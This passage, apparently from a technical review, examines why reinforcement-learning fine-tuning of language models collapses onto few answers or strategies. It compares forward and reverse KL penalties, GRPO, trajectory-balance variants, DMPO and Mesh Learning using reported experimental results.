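The new target is much flatter than the usual one, though still sharp. Suppose two answers each have a prior probability of one half, their rewards are 1.0 and 0.9, and the KL weight is 0.001. The forward penalty makes the better answer 200 times as probable as the other, while the reverse penalty makes it 10⁴³ times as probable. Under the forward penalty, the second answer gets 0.5% of the draws, so it turns up occasionally, but far too rarely if the two answers are nearly equally good. If two answers have the same reward, both penalties preserve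 the ratio of their prior probabilities.

In their clearest language-model test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters, to write either 1 or 2 at random. Both answers earned a reward of 1. Across several KL weights and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already preferred. The researchers then changed the rewards so that the target distribution gave all good answers equal probability. In many of these runs, the model learned to write 1 and 2 almost equally often, and the method worked with either direction of the KL penalty.

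This is good evidence that changing the target can prevent collapse. But the original target would have kept both answers in the starting model's proportions, so that target alone doesn't explain the runs that ended with only one. The second cause, in which training amplifies an initial preference before the weak penalty can correct it, seems to fit those runs better.

In the more careful ICLR 2026 version of the abstract, GX-Chen and colleagues write that the penalty determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. They find that, under common settings, penalties in either direction tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region.

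Results from full-scale tasks are inconclusive. On open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B, the modified rewards produced an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer with a forward penalty and 4.1 with a reverse one, with standard errors of about 0.25, compared with 4.0 for the starting model. On mathematics, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better than a forward one for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This was probably because the forward penalty kept the model's choices more random than is useful for mathematics, according to the paper. That may be true if the goal is one correct answer, but it doesn't show which penalty keeps more of the valid explanations.

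### Collapse with rewards of 0 and 1

Dymetman's May 2026 analysis of binary rewards separates the causes especially well because its test problem is small enough to compute everything exactly. The KL penalty favors proportional sampling over repeating a single correct answer, but less strongly as its weight shrinks.

Dymetman also converts the KL weight λ into a more meaningful number, the share of correct answers in the target, μ. If the starting model is correct a fraction A₁ of the time, then

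1/λ = log( μ / (1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A₁) / A₁ )

To reach 90% correct, the KL weight should be about 0.23 for a model that starts at 10% and 0.45 for one that starts at 50%. To reach 99.9% from 10%, it should still be 0.11. The common setting of 0.001 is therefore about a hundred times smaller than the ideal target requires, which makes the penalty correspondingly less able to preserve diversity.

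The test problem has 27 possible sequences of three symbols, nine of which are correct because the first symbol matches the last. The starting model is correct about 35% of the time. The trained network chooses the third symbol after seeing only the second, so it can't reliably copy the first. As the KL weight fell, training gave up most of the correct sequences:

- At 0.2, 97% of the probability was on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout.
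- At 0.1, 97% was on a single sequence.
- At 0.01, that sequence had 99.6%.

The ideal target gives the other six correct sequences about 49% of the probability between them. Forward KL to that target rose to about 6.3, although the best network of this type could have reached 1.0. That network, the mass-covering solution, keeps all the correct sequences, but only 39% of its draws are correct.

Dymetman then let the third symbol depend on both earlier ones, so that the network could represent the target. Exact gradient descent from the starting model still collapsed when the KL weight was very small. Poor exploration cannot explain the collapse, because the gradient covered all 27 sequences, and neither can the ideal target, because it contained all nine correct ones. That leaves the path taken by gradient descent as the cause.

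Reverse KL to the ideal target can't be minimized directly, without the penalty, because it is infinite for any network that gives wrong answers even a tiny probability, as ordinary language models do. Forward KL stays finite, so it can be. It requires samples from the target, but for short answers to checkable questions one can get them by sampling the starting model and keeping the correct answers. If the question is hard, very few of the samples may be correct, which is again the difficulty.

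### Strategy collapse

In October 2026, Huang, Xu and Li argued in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that narrowing can eventually destroy accuracy as well. They group chains of reasoning into strategies. Two chains belong to the same strategy if training updates tend to raise or lower their probabilities together, which one can measure by comparing the gradients of their log-probabilities. On 500 mathematics problems, these groups largely matched solution methods a person would recognize.

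The first theorem shows that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will probably concentrate nearly all the probability on one strategy per question if training continues without a loss of accuracy. The second shows that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to answer a varied set of questions. Training therefore reduces the model's usable strategies until it can no longer sustain its accuracy. In experiments with Qwen and Phi models, accuracy dropped abruptly under all five training recipes, including GRPO with either a KL or a Jensen–Shannon penalty.

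A third theorem is that, under such penalties, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's lead in reward is large enough compared with the penalty's weight. The formula from GX-Chen and colleagues gives a simple version of this result for a forward-KL penalty. Since Λ is larger than the highest reward, the total probability of all the other strategies is at most the KL weight λ divided by the best strategy's lead. With a KL weight of 0.001 and a lead of 0.1, that is at most 1%. So a forward-KL penalty does not prevent concentration either, unless its weight is large enough.

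The theorem assumes that each strategy is a unit with its own fixed reward. Suppose two equally common methods succeed 90% and 80% of the time. If training could adjust every chain separately, the target at a small KL weight would contain only successful chains, and the methods would appear in a ratio of 9 to 8. If training can only raise or lower the probability of a whole method, and the method's reward is its success rate, the same KL weight gives a ratio of 10⁴³ to 1. Real networks lie between these extremes. The collapse that Huang and colleagues describe occurs partly because updates to one chain also affect similar chains, and no choice of target fully controls this effect.

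The proposed remedy, Mesh Learning, changes both exploration and the gradient. A separate language model suggests several solution methods for each training question, the model being trained attempts each of them, and an extra loss term keeps any one method from dominating. Accuracy rose by up to 13.4 percentage points over the baselines for Qwen models and up to 11.5 for Phi models. Balancing the methods this way is useful for solving problems, but it differs from giving each one its posterior probability.

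### Matching a distribution over answers

Several methods aim to match a distribution over answers instead of maximizing reward. FlowRL (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) learns a normalizing constant, as trajectory balance does, and defines a target in which higher-reward answers are exponentially more probable. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that FlowRL is still mode-seeking because it minimizes reverse KL to that target, as trajectory balance does when trained on the sampler's own draws.

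Their own method, DMPO, tries to approximate forward KL within each group of sampled answers:

1. Sample a group of answers to the same question.
2. Compute a target share for each answer in proportion to exp(reward/temperature), so that the shares add up to one within the group.
3. Compute the model's share for each answer from its average log-probability per token (roughly, per word).
4. Add the average squared difference between the two sets of shares to the ordinary GRPO loss.

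The tests used hard optimization problems, such as finding short routes, which have many valid solutions of varying quality. The method raised the quality ratio, a measure of how good the solutions are, from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% on text problems and from 38.4% to 43.1% on problems given as images. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0% and performance on tasks outside the training domain by 2.3%.

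These gains don't show that the model samples in proportion to exp(reward/temperature). For one thing, the average log-probability per token differs from the probability of an answer. If two answers of 1,000 tokens average −0.50 and −0.49 per token, step 3 gives them nearly equal shares, but the model generates the second about 22,000 times as often. The comparison also includes only answers the model has just generated, so it can't restore an answer the model no longer produces. And the total loss still contains GRPO, which favours the answers with the highest reward.

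Li and colleagues blame reverse KL for the collapse under GRPO. However, they derive GRPO as the zero-temperature limit, where the target contains only the highest-reward answers. Using forward KL to the same target wouldn't recover lower-reward answers either, so their argument supports GX-Chen and colleagues at least as much as it supports their own explanation.

### A delay of 50 steps

Fawkes and Hartford tested their adjustable losses by training four language models on a mixture of mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 billion. The training answers were very old, coming from a copy of the model 50 steps behind in a run of only 300 steps. Each question had 16 answers, and each setting had three runs.

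Fawkes and Hartford report that standard GRPO couldn't be used with such a delay, and that an improved version of PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, gave inconsistent results across the models. Training with each of the balance losses was stable without importance weights. As expected, mass-covering losses kept more entropy (randomness in the model's writing), while mode-seeking ones favored reward. The difference in entropy also appeared on competition mathematics and medical questions not used in training, though all the models answered these very poorly.

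The entropy difference probably has little to do with covering more explanations of the same answer. The KL weight was 0.001, so a change of 10 in a chain's log-probability shifts the error by only 0.01. The reward therefore determines nearly all of the error, and because rewards are 0 or 1, all correct answers to a question get almost the same push. The pushes within each question also have to add up to about zero, which fixes the balance between correct and wrong answers. Changing α can then do little except change how much weight each question gets.

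Under the paper's formulas, a question that the model solves 10% of the time gets about 2.2 times as much total push from forward KL (α = 0) as one it solves 90% of the time. Reverse KL gives the two questions the same push, and the χ² loss (α = 2) gives the harder question less than half as much as the easier one. Concentrating on questions that the model already solves would plausibly make it more certain and less varied. So although this experiment is strong evidence that balance losses can handle delayed data, it is weak evidence that a lower α preserves rival lines of reasoning.

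### Shared beginnings and faulty stopping

The March 2026 paper that introduced RapTB, a modified form of trajectory balance, contains the most direct test of proportions. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to write arithmetic expressions equal to 24. This task has about 6,400 solutions, few enough to list, so they could compare the model's output with all of them.

With trajectory balance, the model concentrated on shared beginnings, as described earlier. Subtrajectory balance had a problem with overlapping stretches, which all constrain the stopping probability. Training could reduce the errors by shifting that probability instead of improving the choice of words. The log-probability of stopping where a solution should end fell to about −80, so the model almost never stopped there on its own.

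RapTB keeps trajectory balance as its main loss and adds an error for each partial text, measured from the beginning of the text. Measuring from the beginning avoids most of the conflicts between overlapping stretches. RapTB also gives each partial text credit for the best scores later in the same text, so training on the early words doesn't rely only on the signal from the end. This credit moves the solution slightly away from the target, and the shift shrinks as the weight on the extra term is reduced.

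The table gives results for three sources of replayed examples: a buffer that favors high scores, one that also favors variety in content and length, and one that draws from the full list of solutions.

| Replay and loss | Correct | Distinct solutions | Reported forward KL | Reported reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High scores** | | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 100% | 5 | 11.4 | 1.30 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 23% | 325 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
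| RapTB | 99% | 247 | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| **High scores and variety** | | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 99.6% | 642 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 6% | 331 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| RapTB | 99% | 1,337 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| **Full list of solutions** | | | | |
| Trajectory balance | 92% | 5,198 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Subtrajectory balance | 0.6% | 36 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| RapTB | 94.5% | 5,221 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

With the full list, ordinary trajectory balance found about four-fifths of the solutions. The loss and the network could therefore cover most of the target, and the collapse with the other buffers came mainly from the training data. RapTB's advantage was much smaller with the full list. PPO and GRPO almost never found a correct expression, with success rates of 0.3% and 0.2%.

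Finding more solutions did not always bring the model closer to the target. With the more varied buffer, RapTB found twice as many as trajectory balance but had a higher forward KL. The reported divergences probably compare something coarser than whole expressions, such as how often each symbol appears. Subtrajectory balance has the lowest divergences with that buffer, even though 94% of its expressions are wrong. And if all the solutions were equally probable in the target, a model confined to 642 of 6,400 would have a reverse KL of at least 2.3, but the reported value is 0.18.

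On a molecule-writing task, a model trained with trajectory balance wrote valid molecules 99.8% of the time, but they averaged only about three tokens. With subtrajectory balance, only 33% of molecules were valid. With RapTB and the varied buffer, 98.8% were valid, the average length was 7.4 tokens and the scores were the highest. The stopping problem with subtrajectory balance persisted in larger models, with 31% valid molecules at 3 billion parameters, 39% at 8 billion and 80% at 32 billion.

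### Diverse text is not yet a posterior

None of these experiments shows that a language model samples explanations of real data with the right posterior probabilities. Most measure accuracy, entropy or the number of different answers, and a model could improve on all three while giving rival explanations the wrong probabilities. In the example of the patient on holiday, 50 wordings of the stress explanation would look diverse but still leave out half of the posterior probability.

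Some remedies for collapse aim at a different distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues modify the rewards so that all answers above a threshold are equally probable. If all three explanations for the patient's relief passed the threshold, each would get a third of the draws, although stress should get half. This suits brainstorming or drug discovery, where the goal is a list of good candidates, but an average over the draws would no longer summarize the evidence.

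The arithmetic task comes closest to testing fidelity, because the full set of solutions is known. The results with the full list are encouraging, but the space is small, and the best result depended on putting those solutions in the training data. The test with the numbers 1 and 2 also has a known target, with only two outcomes.

*MaD-RL* (2026) trains language models towards a known distribution and estimates the model's own distribution by counting its answers, so errors in the proportions can be seen directly. Its rewards can be based on forward KL, reverse KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Counting works when there are few possible outcomes. For written explanations, someone would have to group the texts by meaning, then estimate each group's posterior probability independently of the model. This could be done, for example, on small causal problems where all the graphs can be listed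 and scored.
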